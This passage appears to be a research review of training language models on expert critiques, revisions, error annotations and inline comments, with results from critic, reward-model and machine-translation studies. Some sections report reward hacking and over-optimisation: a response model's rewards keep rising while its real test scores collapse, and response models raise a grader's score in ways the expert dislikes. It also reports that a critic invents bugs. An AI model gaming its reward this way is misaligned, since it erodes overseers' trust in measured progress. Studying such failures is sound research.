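Plain imitation is the cheapest way to use expert critiques, but it works poorly. It made the smaller model worse than before training. It improved the larger one by 2.1 points, while training on verdicts alone improved it by 4.3. The comparison is a little unfair because imitation used a fifth of the pairs. Even so, a company that buys critiques for a reward model to copy may be wasting its money.

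The reruns of RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF are also disappointing. Neither beat the outcome reward by more than 0.3 points, and on the larger model both fell slightly below it. RC-GRPO was at a disadvantage because it can only use pairs with critiques, so it trained on 12,000 pairs instead of 60,000. It may have come so close because the reasons made up for the 48,000 missing verdicts, or because the extra verdicts were worth little. The paper doesn't include an outcome reward trained on the same 12,000 pairs, which would have shown which explanation is right. RM-NLHF didn't have this disadvantage. However, competitors ran both methods, and they used different models from those the inventors used.

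EnGRICH scored about 3 points higher than the outcome reward alone on both models. Li and colleagues traced the gain by removing parts of the method from the larger model, which averaged 70.3% with the full method. Its average fell to 69.3% without the second attempts and to 68.2% without Keypoint-F1 in the reward. When the key points affected training only on the 12,000 pairs with critiques, it fell to 67.4%, the same as with the outcome reward alone.

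The biggest drop comes from freezing the part that writes the lists once it has learned from the human critiques. The average is then 66.7%, below the outcome reward. In the full method this part keeps learning, and on pairs without human critiques it is rewarded when its list scores critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. So lists learned from human critiques did not help on this model until they were adjusted to fit the verdicts on pairs without human critiques.

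### What a "flawed" critique is

In all these experiments, a critique counts as flawed when it disagrees with a reference, usually what human annotators wrote. Such a critique may still be correct about the answers, for example when it identifies a real error that the annotators missed. It may also match the annotators' actual reasons for their judgments, which can differ from the reasons they wrote down.

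An example in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second problem. Someone says that their presentation went terribly. One answer sympathises and offers a short bulleted list of advice, while the other lectures about the amygdala. The reference reason for preferring the first is empathy, so a reward model that prefers it but praises the bullets counts as right for the wrong reason. That verdict is probably correct, but suppose a human judge had liked the tidy list and then written "empathy" because that seemed the better thing to say. The model would then have given the judge's real reason, and training would teach it to stop doing so. This possibility isn't far-fetched, since experiments on choice blindness show that people can sincerely defend choices they never made.

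The measured rate of flawed critiques also depends heavily on who measures it and how. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro merge the HelpSteer3 annotators' reviews into one reference reason per pair, then judge whether each tested model's critiques captured it. They found flawed critiques in 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, less than half of the 26.1% in RM-NLHF. Gemini 3 Pro's own rate was the lowest, at 5.6%, as one would expect when a model grades itself against reference reasons it wrote. Li and colleagues got very different results for one model, EnGRICH, from two measures of agreement with human critiques. Only 17% of its correct verdicts had flawed critiques on the core-argument test, but its critiques averaged an F1 of just 19% under strict one-to-one matching of points.

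Wang, Wang and colleagues tested their similarity score on the 49 hand-labelled critiques from the previous section. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they used to measure the rates of flawed critiques, matched the labels in 45 cases. GPT-5 mini, which they used in training, matched them in 42. With so few cases, GPT-5 mini's true accuracy could plausibly be between 73% and 93%. That is accurate enough for a training signal, which can tolerate noise, but too rough to tell whether a quarter of a model's correct verdicts have bad reasons or only an eighth.

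Still, the scores evidently measure something that matters in training. Lai and colleagues compared two reward models that agreed with the human verdicts on HelpSteer3 about equally often, 74.7% and 74.1% of the time. The first gave flawed critiques with 59% of its correct verdicts, and the second with 40%. They used each to train the same response model. With the first, the response model's rewards kept rising while its scores on outside tests collapsed. With the second, its test scores improved. Across the handful of reward models they tried, the response model's later performance had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of judgments that had both a correct verdict and a sound critique, but only 0.37 with the share of correct verdicts. With so few reward models, neither figure is precise.

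Li and colleagues also trained response models and tested them on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions. The outcome-only reward model lowered the score from 84.8% to 83.7%, while EnGRICH raised it to 87.1%. Like the code results, this gain is hard to explain as a model learning to flatter the annotators.

### What the human text adds

These results don't show that a human had to write the reasons. In the experiments described in the previous section, Just and colleagues got useful training data from language models that had only the answers and the verdict. Con-J, another early example, is described in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye and colleagues, 2024). It samples several judgments from a model, each with its own critique, and trains the model to prefer those that reach the right verdict. Li and colleagues tested a baseline that uses nearly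 the same method, shown in the third row of the table. It improved the two models by 2.9 and 3.8 points without any human-written reasons.

R-Align, the most thorough recent case, gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and the critique captures the reference reason. The references for HelpSteer3 draw on what the annotators wrote, but for all the other training data, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reason after seeing the verdict. For a 14-billion-parameter reward model, the rate of flawed critiques on HelpSteer3 was 29.2% with R-Align, compared with 46.9% with outcome-only training. A response model trained with the R-Align reward model averaged 61.7% on eight tests, compared with 59.4% for one trained with the outcome-only version. Lai and colleagues did not test the two kinds of reference separately, so it is unclear which produced the improvements.

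An experiment in EnGRICH comes closest to isolating the effect of the human critiques. Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 pairs and verdicts the same and used 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 human critiques. Benchmark scores, agreement with human critiques and the accuracy of the key points all improved as the number rose.

That is encouraging, but the gain may not come from the human critiques alone. Qwen3.7-Max, a far more capable model than either of those being trained, turned the critiques into lists of key points and marked sample critiques against the lists. It did not do this for pairs without human critiques, so a run with 12,000 critiques has both more human text and much more guidance from a strong model than a run with none. None of the four projects includes a control run in which Qwen3.7-Max writes key points for the same 12,000 pairs without seeing what the annotators wrote. Such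 a run would probably recover part of the gain, given how well invented reasons worked for R-Align.

The 49 hand-labelled critiques give some indication of what the rest are like. Wang, Wang and colleagues also asked language models to judge those 49 without seeing the human labels.

| Model checking the critique | Agreement with hand labels, without the human critique | With the human critique (core arguments) |
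|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |

The human critiques evidently contained information these models could not generate on their own. Some of the gap may exist because the people who made the labels had access to those critiques. The gap also shrinks from 47 points for the weakest model to 18 for the strongest, and all three models are now old. Human critiques may well help less when a reward model already detects most of what an ordinary annotator would.

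Reasons written by domain experts might have a different effect, because experts notice things that ordinary annotators and current models don't. But these experiments don't compare experts with ordinary annotators. HelpSteer3 assigns annotators by subject, so its data can't separate the effect of a programmer's expertise from the effect of the question being about code. To separate them, programmers and non-programmers would have to write reasons for the same pairs, and a separate reward model would have to be trained on each group's reasons.

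All the experiments also hold the verdicts fixed, which probably understates the value of asking for reasons. The HelpSteer3 annotators had to justify every choice. If this made them choose more carefully, as Wang, Liu and colleagues believe, then the outcome-only models also benefited from the written reasons, even though they were not trained on them. To measure this, a second group of annotators could judge the same pairs without writing anything.

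## Training experiments on models that revise or criticise

Critiques can also train the response model directly, without a reward model. A hospital could give letter A and the physician's complaint about the apixaban to a language model, ask for a corrected letter, and train the letter-writing model to imitate it. If the hospital can test whether a correction worked, it can instead use reinforcement learning to make successful corrections more likely. It can also train a separate model, called a critic, to write comments like the physician's, to help people or other models find errors they would otherwise miss.

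In the early studies, from 2022 to 2024, people wrote the critiques that models learned from. In most of the recent studies, another language model serves as the expert, often one that has seen the right answer.

### Imitating revisions

For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues hired annotators to judge Reddit post summaries written by a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. For each of 5,000 posts, one annotator chose the better of two summaries, described the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. The data and the later human evaluations cost $40,000.

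Their method, imitation learning from language feedback, has three steps:

1. A language model reads the post, the flawed summary and the annotator's comment, and writes five revisions.
2. The same model estimates how likely each revision is to have dealt with the comment, and the highest-scoring revision goes into the training set.
3. The response model learns to produce that revision from the post alone.

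The last step leaves out the flawed summary and the comment, so the model has to learn to write the better summary on its first attempt. Evaluators then compared each model's summaries with the human-written ones.

| Model | How often evaluators preferred its summary to the human one |
|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5% |
| Trained on the original model's unrevised summaries | 27.3% |
| Trained on the human summaries | 28.9% |
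| Trained on the revisions | 31.3% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the revisions' lead over the human summaries is weak evidence. A reward model trained on the annotators' comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries from the original model, and its picks beat the output of every fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned models were at a disadvantage because they wrote only one summary each. In a separate evaluation, the reward model chose among 64 summaries from the model trained on revisions, and evaluators preferred its picks to the human summary 50.8% of the time. The critiques and the comparisons probably taught somewhat different things.

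Scheurer and colleagues also checked whether the revisions were better because of the comments. When the model revised its summary without a comment, evaluators preferred the revision to the original 59.4% of the time. With the comment this rose to 63.9%, and choosing the best of five revisions raised it to 69.1%. Much of the improvement therefore came from trying again. Even the best-of-five revisions fixed the main flaw only 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for revisions written without the comment. Current models follow comments far better, but any study of revisions still needs a control in which the model revises without a comment.

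The wording of the comments may also have mattered. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers wrote the comments themselves, and 100 were enough to beat the original model, whereas the same number from hired annotators was not. Scheurer and colleagues suspect this is because their own comments often stated what the summary should include, which would fit the theory of Xu and colleagues.

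### Critics that help people find errors

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models to imitate critiques written by hired labelers. The labelers criticised summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary described a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

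To test the critic, they asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. Labelers with the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Because labelers might have accepted bad criticisms, some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and recorded beforehand. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with the critiques. The writers considered 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones.

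Planting a flaw makes this a fairly reliable test of whether critiques are correct, because nobody has to decide afterwards whether the flaw was real. Labelers still judged the model's critiques substantially less helpful than human ones.

Saunders and colleagues also found that their models could recognise some flawed answers without being able to identify the flaw in a written critique. Larger models were better at both recognising flaws and writing critiques, but there was no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities was closing. Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell seems to apply to these models too, so their critiques may be incomplete for much the same reason as a physician's.

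*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained to review code. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They also compared critiques of the code, and OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model and then the critic. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, and contractors generally preferred its critiques to human ones.

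The human reviewers took a median of 50 minutes per task and sometimes lacked the knowledge the code required. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* acknowledges that they do not represent the best possible human performance. They were typical of the people OpenAI was paying to check ChatGPT's work, so the result matters to anyone who buys critiques from a similar workforce, but it doesn't show that CriticGPT could beat an expert in the relevant kind of software.

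CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, which can lead a reviewer to mark down good code. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented bugs. A critic that makes more complaints has more chances to mention the real bug, as with the early version of RM-NLHF.

### Reinforcing revisions that succeed

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Critique-GRPO, a method first published in 2025. It gives response models a second attempt, much as EnGRICH does for reward models. When all of a model's answers to a question are wrong, another model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, writes a step-by-step critique of each. The response model then revises its answers, and the method adds a few revisions to the original answers, choosing correct ones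 first. Training treats these revisions as if the model had seen only the question, and gives extra weight to words that the model would have been unlikely to produce.

One experiment used questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, still got wrong in all four attempts after ordinary reinforcement learning. These made up 29% of the training questions. The model corrected its answers to 7% of them when told only that its solution was incorrect, and adding the right final answer did not help. It corrected 55% when given step-by-step critiques.

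The effect on final performance was less dramatic. The table gives average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Imitating correct revisions | 35.2 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without critiques | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| With revisions after "incorrect" | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| With revisions after "incorrect" and the right answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
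| With revisions after a step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Revisions made after the single word "incorrect", with no reason given, accounted for more than 40% of the improvement over reinforcement learning without critiques. The step-by-step critiques added another 2 to 2.5 points. Imitating revisions did much worse than reinforcement learning without critiques, so a developer who can check answers automatically has little reason to use imitation alone.

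The choice of critic made little difference. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% when it criticised its own answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, a specialised critic with 7 billion parameters worked slightly better than GPT-4o. The differences would probably be larger if the method depended on the critic's expertise. Much of the gain probably came from rewarding the revisions, and mathematics is unusual in having answers that a program can check.

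### Rewarding critics for better revisions

Developers can also keep the response model fixed and train the critic. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) first rewarded the critic whenever the revised answer was right. The critic became too cautious and tended to leave wrong answers uncorrected. When they gave most of the reward for turning wrong answers into right ones, the critic became too aggressive and led the response model to abandon correct answers. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, but not both.

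To solve this, they first train the critic only to judge whether the original answer is right. They then add the reward for successful revisions and keep the reward for correct judgments. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 36.9% of problems without a critic, 46.1% with a critic from the best earlier method, and 48.6% with this critic. This critic's judgments were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the earlier one.

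Xi and colleagues had a small model write the initial 6,000 critiques, then filtered them by whether the revision was correct. They used no critiques from people or stronger models, and the critic learned everything else from the answer key.

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, extend the idea to dialogue and summaries, where there is no answer key. The response model writes five revisions for each critique, and a larger model compares each revision with the original response. The critique's reward is the share of those comparisons that the revisions win, with ties counting as half. They also train a critic in the more usual way, on the larger model's preferences between the critiques themselves.

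When one small critic had the first kind of training, GPT-4 preferred the revised answer to the original 81.1% of the time. With the second kind, it did so 72.3% of the time, about the same as when response models revised their answers without a critic (72.6%). So critiques that seem good to a reader may not be the ones that help a writer. The readers here were language models, but the result should concern companies that check the quality of expert critiques only by reading them.

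### Explaining an agent's mistakes

The most direct comparison between critiques and corrections comes from agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, trained four agents to handle airline and retail customers and to buy products in a simulated online shop. Their method, CAFT, works as follows:

1. The agent attempts each training task 16 times.
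2. A critic, Google's Gemma 4 31B, reviews every step. If a step is wrong, it writes a critique and the action the agent should have taken.
3. The mistake stays in the transcript, followed by a message that the step was incorrect. The agent learns to write the critique and then the right action.

The trained agents get no critiques during testing. Because the critic supplies both a critique and a correction for every mistake, Zeng and colleagues could train on either one and keep everything else the same.

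| What the agent learned to produce after a mistake | Average success |
|---|---|
| No training | 42.8% |
| The corrected action, with the mistake deleted | 51.2% |
| The corrected action, with the mistake left in | 52.5% |
| The critique only | 57.4% |
| The critique and the corrected action | 59.5% |

These are averages over the four agents and two kinds of task. Critiques beat corrections in all eight combinations, by 5.0 points on average. The difference was 17.7 points for one agent in the online shop. Without that result, agents still improved more from learning to explain what was wrong than from learning what to do instead, by an average of 3.1 points.

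The critic had a large advantage over an ordinary reviewer because it could see the reference actions, the grading criteria and the simulated customer's hidden instructions. When Zeng and colleagues took this information away, success on the customer-service tasks fell by 7.5 percentage points on average across three agents. Replacing the critic's detailed instructions on what counts as a mistake with minimal ones lowered success by only about 2.7 points.

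When the critic lacked the privileged information, two of the three agents did worse than agents trained only on the corrected actions of a fully informed critic. The critic's knowledge mattered at least as much there as its explanations. The critic also didn't have to be more capable than the agent. Gemma 4 31B improved from 65.1% to 69.4% on customer service by learning from critiques it wrote of its own attempts while it could see the reference actions.

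Privileged information could have taught the agents to make things up, as might happen if a physician's critique mentions a dose change that isn't in the model's notes. Perhaps this didn't happen because an airline agent can look up a booking or ask the customer, whereas a model writing a discharge letter from a fixed set of notes has no way to get the missing information.

### Critiques of stories and research plans

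Stories and research plans have no reference actions, so they are closer to the work that companies need experts to judge. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI safety research. Two versions of Claude Opus, a stronger model from Anthropic, stood in for the expert and gave each story or plan a long critique and a score.

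Ye and Benton use the critiques to train a weaker model as a grader, then use the grader to train the response model. Over time, the response model learns to raise its score in ways the expert does not like, which is known as over-optimisation. To prevent this, they regularly collect new critiques of the response model's latest work and use them to retrain the grader.

Training the response models directly on the expert's scores served as the benchmark and required on the order of 100,000 judgments. A grader trained on 3,000 critiques, plus 1,500 more in each later round, recovered about 80% of the improvement from this direct training for stories and all of it for research plans. A grader trained only on the expert's scores did much worse on the stories. Over-optimisation set in within 200 training steps in every round, even though this grader started with 20,000 scores.

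That is impressive evidence for critiques, but the grader trained on them also wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the other gave a score directly. Testing a grader that reasons in writing but learns only from scores, like the outcome-trained reward models in the previous section, would show how much of the difference came from the critiques.

Turning the critiques into a rubric worked less well. A strong model read the expert's judgments ten at a time and wrote rubrics for the grader's prompt. Training with these rubrics recovered about 35% of the improvement on both tasks, which for research plans was no better than using the original grading prompt. A rubric in a prompt doesn't change the grader's weights, though, so this isn't a clean comparison of rubrics and critiques either.

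### What a simulated expert leaves out

No person wrote any of the critiques in the five recent projects, from Critique-GRPO to the stories and research plans. This helps research because a model can supply a score, a correction and a critique for the same piece of work thousands of times, and experimenters can then change what they train on while keeping the same judge. The results are good evidence that a judge's explanation can be more useful for training than the same judge's correction, and perhaps than its score. They provide much less evidence about whether the same is true of a physician's explanation.

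The most obvious difference is that Gemma 4 31B had an answer key with the exact requirements of every task, whereas a physician's knowledge of a patient is partial and sometimes wrong. The 7.5-point drop in CAFT could be an argument for hiring experts, since they know what a task requires without looking it up, but none of the experiments shows how quickly the benefit of critiques declines as the critic's knowledge gets worse in the ways that human knowledge does.

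A simulated expert's critique also captures more of its judgment than a human expert's does. In the story experiment, Claude Opus wrote about a story's merits before choosing a score, so its critique probably contained most of what the score depended on. That may be why Ye and Benton found that graders learned as much from critiques alone as from critiques with scores. A physician may have decided against letter A before she writes a word, partly for reasons she can't state, so a company that kept only her critique would lose part of her judgment.

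The story experiment also defines success as a higher score from the same model that wrote the critiques. This fairly tests whether a response model can learn one judge's standards, but people might not agree that the stories had improved. Human critiques are also expensive. OpenAI's contractors spent 50 minutes on each piece of code, and at that rate the first 3,000 critiques alone would take 2,500 hours. Human experts would probably write less than Claude Opus, and none of these experiments tests how well training works when critiques are a few sentences instead of a long report.

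Jeong and colleagues studied the edits that practising clinicians made to AI-drafted notes. These edits correct the notes without giving reasons, and the agents in CAFT learned less from corrections than from critiques. If the same holds for clinical notes, asking clinicians to explain their edits could be worth the extra minute it takes.

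## Studies of error annotations and inline comments

Like an edit, an error annotation or inline comment shows which words an expert objected to. A model that learns from a critique of the whole text may instead have to work out which sentence the criticism is about. Marking the words also lets a second expert look at the same ones and agree or disagree, which is hard with a general comment such as "reads badly". Much of the evidence comes from machine translation, where professional translators mark errors in this way.

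### Scoring a translation by its errors

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is an error annotation scheme that grew out of two EU research projects in the 2010s. Its categories include omission and grammar. A major error may mislead the reader, while a minor one is only a noticeable imperfection. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) proposed the weights that many researchers now use: 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation. A passage too garbled to annotate gets 25.

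Suppose a German hospital letter says "Wegen ihres niedrigen Gewichts haben wir Apixaban auf 2,5 mg zweimal täglich reduziert", meaning that the team reduced the patient's apixaban to 2.5 mg twice a day because of her low weight, and a system translates it as "Because of her low weight, we have increased Apixaban on 2,5 mg twice daily."

| Marked words | Category | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
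| increased | Mistranslation | major | 5 |
| on | Grammar | minor | 1 |
| Apixaban | Spelling (capital letter) | minor | 1 |
| 2,5 | Punctuation | minor | 0.1 |

The sentence scores 7.1, where 0 is perfect. A second translator might call the error in "2,5" major because an English reader could take it for 25. That rating would raise the score to 12. The final score is the average of the two, 9.55.

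MQM calculates a sentence's score entirely from the translator's error marks and doesn't ask for an overall rating, so the score may differ from the translator's own opinion. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) also studies Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler scheme that drops the error categories and has annotators give their own score from 0 to 100. Researchers could use ESA data to check how much of a translator's overall judgment the marks explain.

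### Expertise or marking?

WMT, an annual machine translation competition, ranked its 2020 Chinese-to-English entries by crowd workers' ratings. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators use MQM to annotate the best entries and two human translations. The resulting ranking was negatively correlated with the crowd workers' ranking. Both human translations came top under MQM, but the crowd workers had rated only one of them, and it came last of nine. The crowd workers had compared each entry with another human translation instead of the Chinese original, which probably made it harder to rate the entries well.

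The raters' expertise, rather than the error marking, explains most of the change in the rankings. Freitag and colleagues also had other professional translators give each passage a plain score from 0 to 6. In both language directions they studied, these scores ranked the systems almost exactly as MQM did, with one swap and one tie. Crowd workers using the same scale still ranked one of the human translations from Chinese seventh out of ten.

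The marks are more useful for finding out what is wrong. Machine translations from English to German lost 4.3 times as many points to mistranslation as human translations did, but fewer than half as many to added content. A developer can act on that breakdown, whereas a plain score only shows that one system is worse.

### How often two translators mark the same words

If one translator marks "increased" and another marks "have increased", they have found the same error but drawn its boundaries differently. Counting any overlap as a match gives an F1 of 1 for this pair. Counting shared characters gives 0.78, and requiring identical boundaries gives 0. The table compares annotators' agreement on the first two measures.

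| Annotations | Any overlap | Shared characters |
|---|---|---|
| MQM, two language pairs from WMT 2023 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| MQM, web pages in 70 language pairs | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| ESA, 14 language pairs from WMT 2025 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| LQM, 377 items | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The first three rows come from Almaghout and colleagues. The last comes from *LQM* (2026), which describes a version of MQM with more linguistic detail. The LQM annotators agreed much more about where the errors were than annotators of the other three datasets did, but their F1 fell to 0.39 when a match also required the same boundaries, error type and severity. The first three datasets consist mostly of long passages, which may explain part of the gap between the datasets.

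Agreement also depends on the kind of error. In the WMT 2023 data, it was 0.37 for mistranslations, 0.19 for awkward style, and only 0.10 for judgments that a passage had no errors. Almaghout and colleagues report in their summary of *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) that marking two translations side by side makes the marks more consistent.

Two translators may mark different words because they disagree or because each has missed something. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators check finished annotations without telling them whose they were. When translators checked their own work, they deleted about 10% of their marks and added 30% more for Chinese to English and 41% more for English to German. First annotations evidently miss a lot, but rechecking raised agreement between independent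 translators only from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese to English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English to German, so most of the disagreement remained.

An error that a translator didn't notice can't have influenced her judgment, so the missed errors don't show that stated reasons are incomplete in the sense used here.

Riley and colleagues also tested whether the translators would reject incorrect marks. They picked random words that no earlier annotator had marked and labelled them as major errors. The translators left 13% of these false marks unchanged for Chinese and 25% for German, and one translator kept 79%. When companies have experts check critiques written by a model, some experts will probably approve criticisms they would not have made themselves.

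When a fault affects a whole text, marking individual words adds nothing to an overall verdict. For example, about 60% of the WMT 2025 translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The human annotators gave these translations a score of zero and agreed with one another almost perfectly. The language models that Almaghout and colleagues tested gave them high scores, despite instructions to give zero for the wrong variety.

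### Labels on steps and sentences

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an OpenAI paper, introduced PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of model-written math solutions. The paper also compared step labels with labels on whole solutions, using a large reward model instead of human annotators to supply both kinds for the same solutions. Smaller reward models learned more from the step labels at every amount of data tested.

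The solutions and the judge were the same in both cases, so the advantage must come from the extra detail in the step labels. This fits Xu and colleagues' theoretical result about feedback that locates the first wrong step. Checking only the final answer worked worst, partly because bad reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer.

Later papers are less favourable. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that models still struggle to find the first wrong step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a response model can learn to exploit flaws in a reward model that scores steps. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that such reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in the standard collections, and do worse than models that criticise each step in words.

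Human step labels may also be becoming unnecessary in mathematics. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for correctly judging whether whole solutions were right also got better at checking individual steps. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments in which outcome rewards encouraged bad critiques. But the method relies on the steps determining whether the solution is right, and on the model needing to reason to judge the solution. A physician's preference between two discharge letters doesn't meet these conditions, since a model can guess it from length or style.

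*Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) applies step labels to medical notes. In one example, an invented prescription for ibuprofen gets a low score as a step in the treatment plan. A missing MRI scan has no step of its own, so it lowers a separate score for completeness.

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared marked errors in ordinary text with preferences between whole answers. Crowd workers marked irrelevant passages and false statements in answers to factual questions, and noted missing information. The same workers compared pairs of answers without marking anything. Each task took about six minutes per question.

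The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error. Two of the models scored the answer piece by piece, and the third scored the whole answer for missing information. In the final test of 200 questions, workers preferred the response model trained on marked errors 61 times (30.5%) and the one trained on comparisons 49 times (24.5%), and the rest were ties. Chance could easily produce that difference. The result for missing information was clearer, with 39 wins to 19.

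The marks also gave the type of each error, so this experiment can't show how much the location helped. Another experiment in the paper tested the effect of location by using an automatic toxicity scorer to rate either each sentence or the whole text. Training on whole-text ratings reduced GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.192 to 0.130, while training on sentence ratings reduced it to 0.081.

The crowd workers rarely agreed on the exact boundaries of an error, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained one. Wu and colleagues therefore trained on whole sentences or clauses. Translators' disagreements about boundaries may also matter little to a developer who only needs to know which sentences contain errors.

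### Learning a rubric from inline comments

An inline comment combines a place with a free-text criticism. The physician might highlight "continue her usual medication" in letter A and write "We halved her apixaban." Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, test whether a model can infer an expert's general criteria from such comments well enough to predict what the expert will write about new work. Their method has four steps:

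1. A language model reads the training comments and writes a rubric. Each criterion says when it applies, what to point out and how it differs from similar criteria, with examples.
2. The model receives a text, a highlighted passage and the rubric. It writes the comment it expects from the expert and lists the criteria it used.
3. A judge model compares this with the expert's actual comment, gives a score from 0 to 10 and explains the mismatch.
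4. The rubric-writing model uses the mismatches to add missing criteria, split broad ones and merge duplicates.

Steps 2 to 4 run for ten rounds on the training comments. The rubric that does best on a second set of comments is then given a final test on new texts.

| What the commenting model receives | Average of nine tasks | Research proposals | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 2.90 | 3.00 | 7.98 |
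| Three similar past comments | 3.97 | 3.05 | 8.39 |
| First rubric | 4.66 | 3.21 | 8.54 |
| Rubric repaired from mismatches | 4.93 | 3.42 | 8.71 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first rubric. The average is also weak evidence about real experts, because people wrote the comments in only two of the nine tasks, the research proposals and the essays. In the other seven, a language model generated comments from explicit rubrics. The full method raised scores by an average of 2.4 points on those seven tasks, but by only 0.6 on the two with human comments.

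The proposal test used one reviewer's 43 comments on three proposals, and scores varied noticeably between runs. The increase from 3.00 to 3.42 is therefore weak evidence that the rubric captured anything about how this reviewer judges.

### What the rubric fails to predict

A biology task, one of the seven with made-up comments, shows why it would be premature to attribute the rest of the reviewer's comments to tacit knowledge. The judge model gave the learned rubric full marks for matching the reference rubric behind the comments, so no unstated criteria were left to discover. Yet the predicted comments scored only 2.75. A rubric can list everything that could be wrong with a text without specifying which of those problems the comment on a particular passage is about.

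In one of the research proposals, the student had written that the planned approach needs a lot of computing power. The reviewer replied that it needs the power for training but not for deployment, and asked whether that was an advantage. The model predicted that the reviewer would praise the student for mentioning the constraint, and scored 3. The reviewer's point was explicit in the comment, but it concerned one claim in one proposal, so a rubric based on other proposals would be unlikely to include it.

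Scores also depend on which model writes the comments. On three of the tasks with made-up comments, the average was 4.14 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.69 with DeepSeek v4 Pro and 3.52 with GPT-5.4 on a low reasoning setting. Gemini was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own comments. Even so, a better model would probably predict some of what now looks unpredictable.

Some of the rest may be noise. Peer reviewers often disagree with one another, and a reviewer might not make the same comment twice. To measure this, Yoshida and colleagues could ask the reviewer to comment on the same 43 passages again some months later, then have the judge model score the new comments against the old ones. If the new comments also scored about 3.4, the rubric would already predict the reviewer's comments as well as the reviewer could. A score of 8 would mean the reviewer was consistent in ways the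 rubric had missed, because of tacit criteria or knowledge of the subject.

The prediction task also leaves out a difficult part of the reviewer's job, because the model receives passages that the reviewer has already chosen. Much of expertise may be knowing where to look. The position of an inline comment preserves some of that knowledge, even if the reviewer couldn't say why the passage stood out.

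## Laboratory experiments on whether people know their reasons

A highlighted sentence shows where a reviewer objected, but not whether her comment names what actually bothered her. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether the reasons people give are the ones that influenced them, and sometimes whether people give all of those reasons.

### Nisbett and Wilson's studies

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. The researchers found the effect by accident, after failing to influence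 shoppers with scent.

In another of their studies, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students said that the accent and mannerisms had made them like him less, when their dislike of him had made the accent irritating. A physician writing a critique could make the same mistake. If she dislikes letter A as a whole, she may start to find its layout annoying and then give the layout as her reason.

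People also named features that had no effect. Students read an episode from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact.

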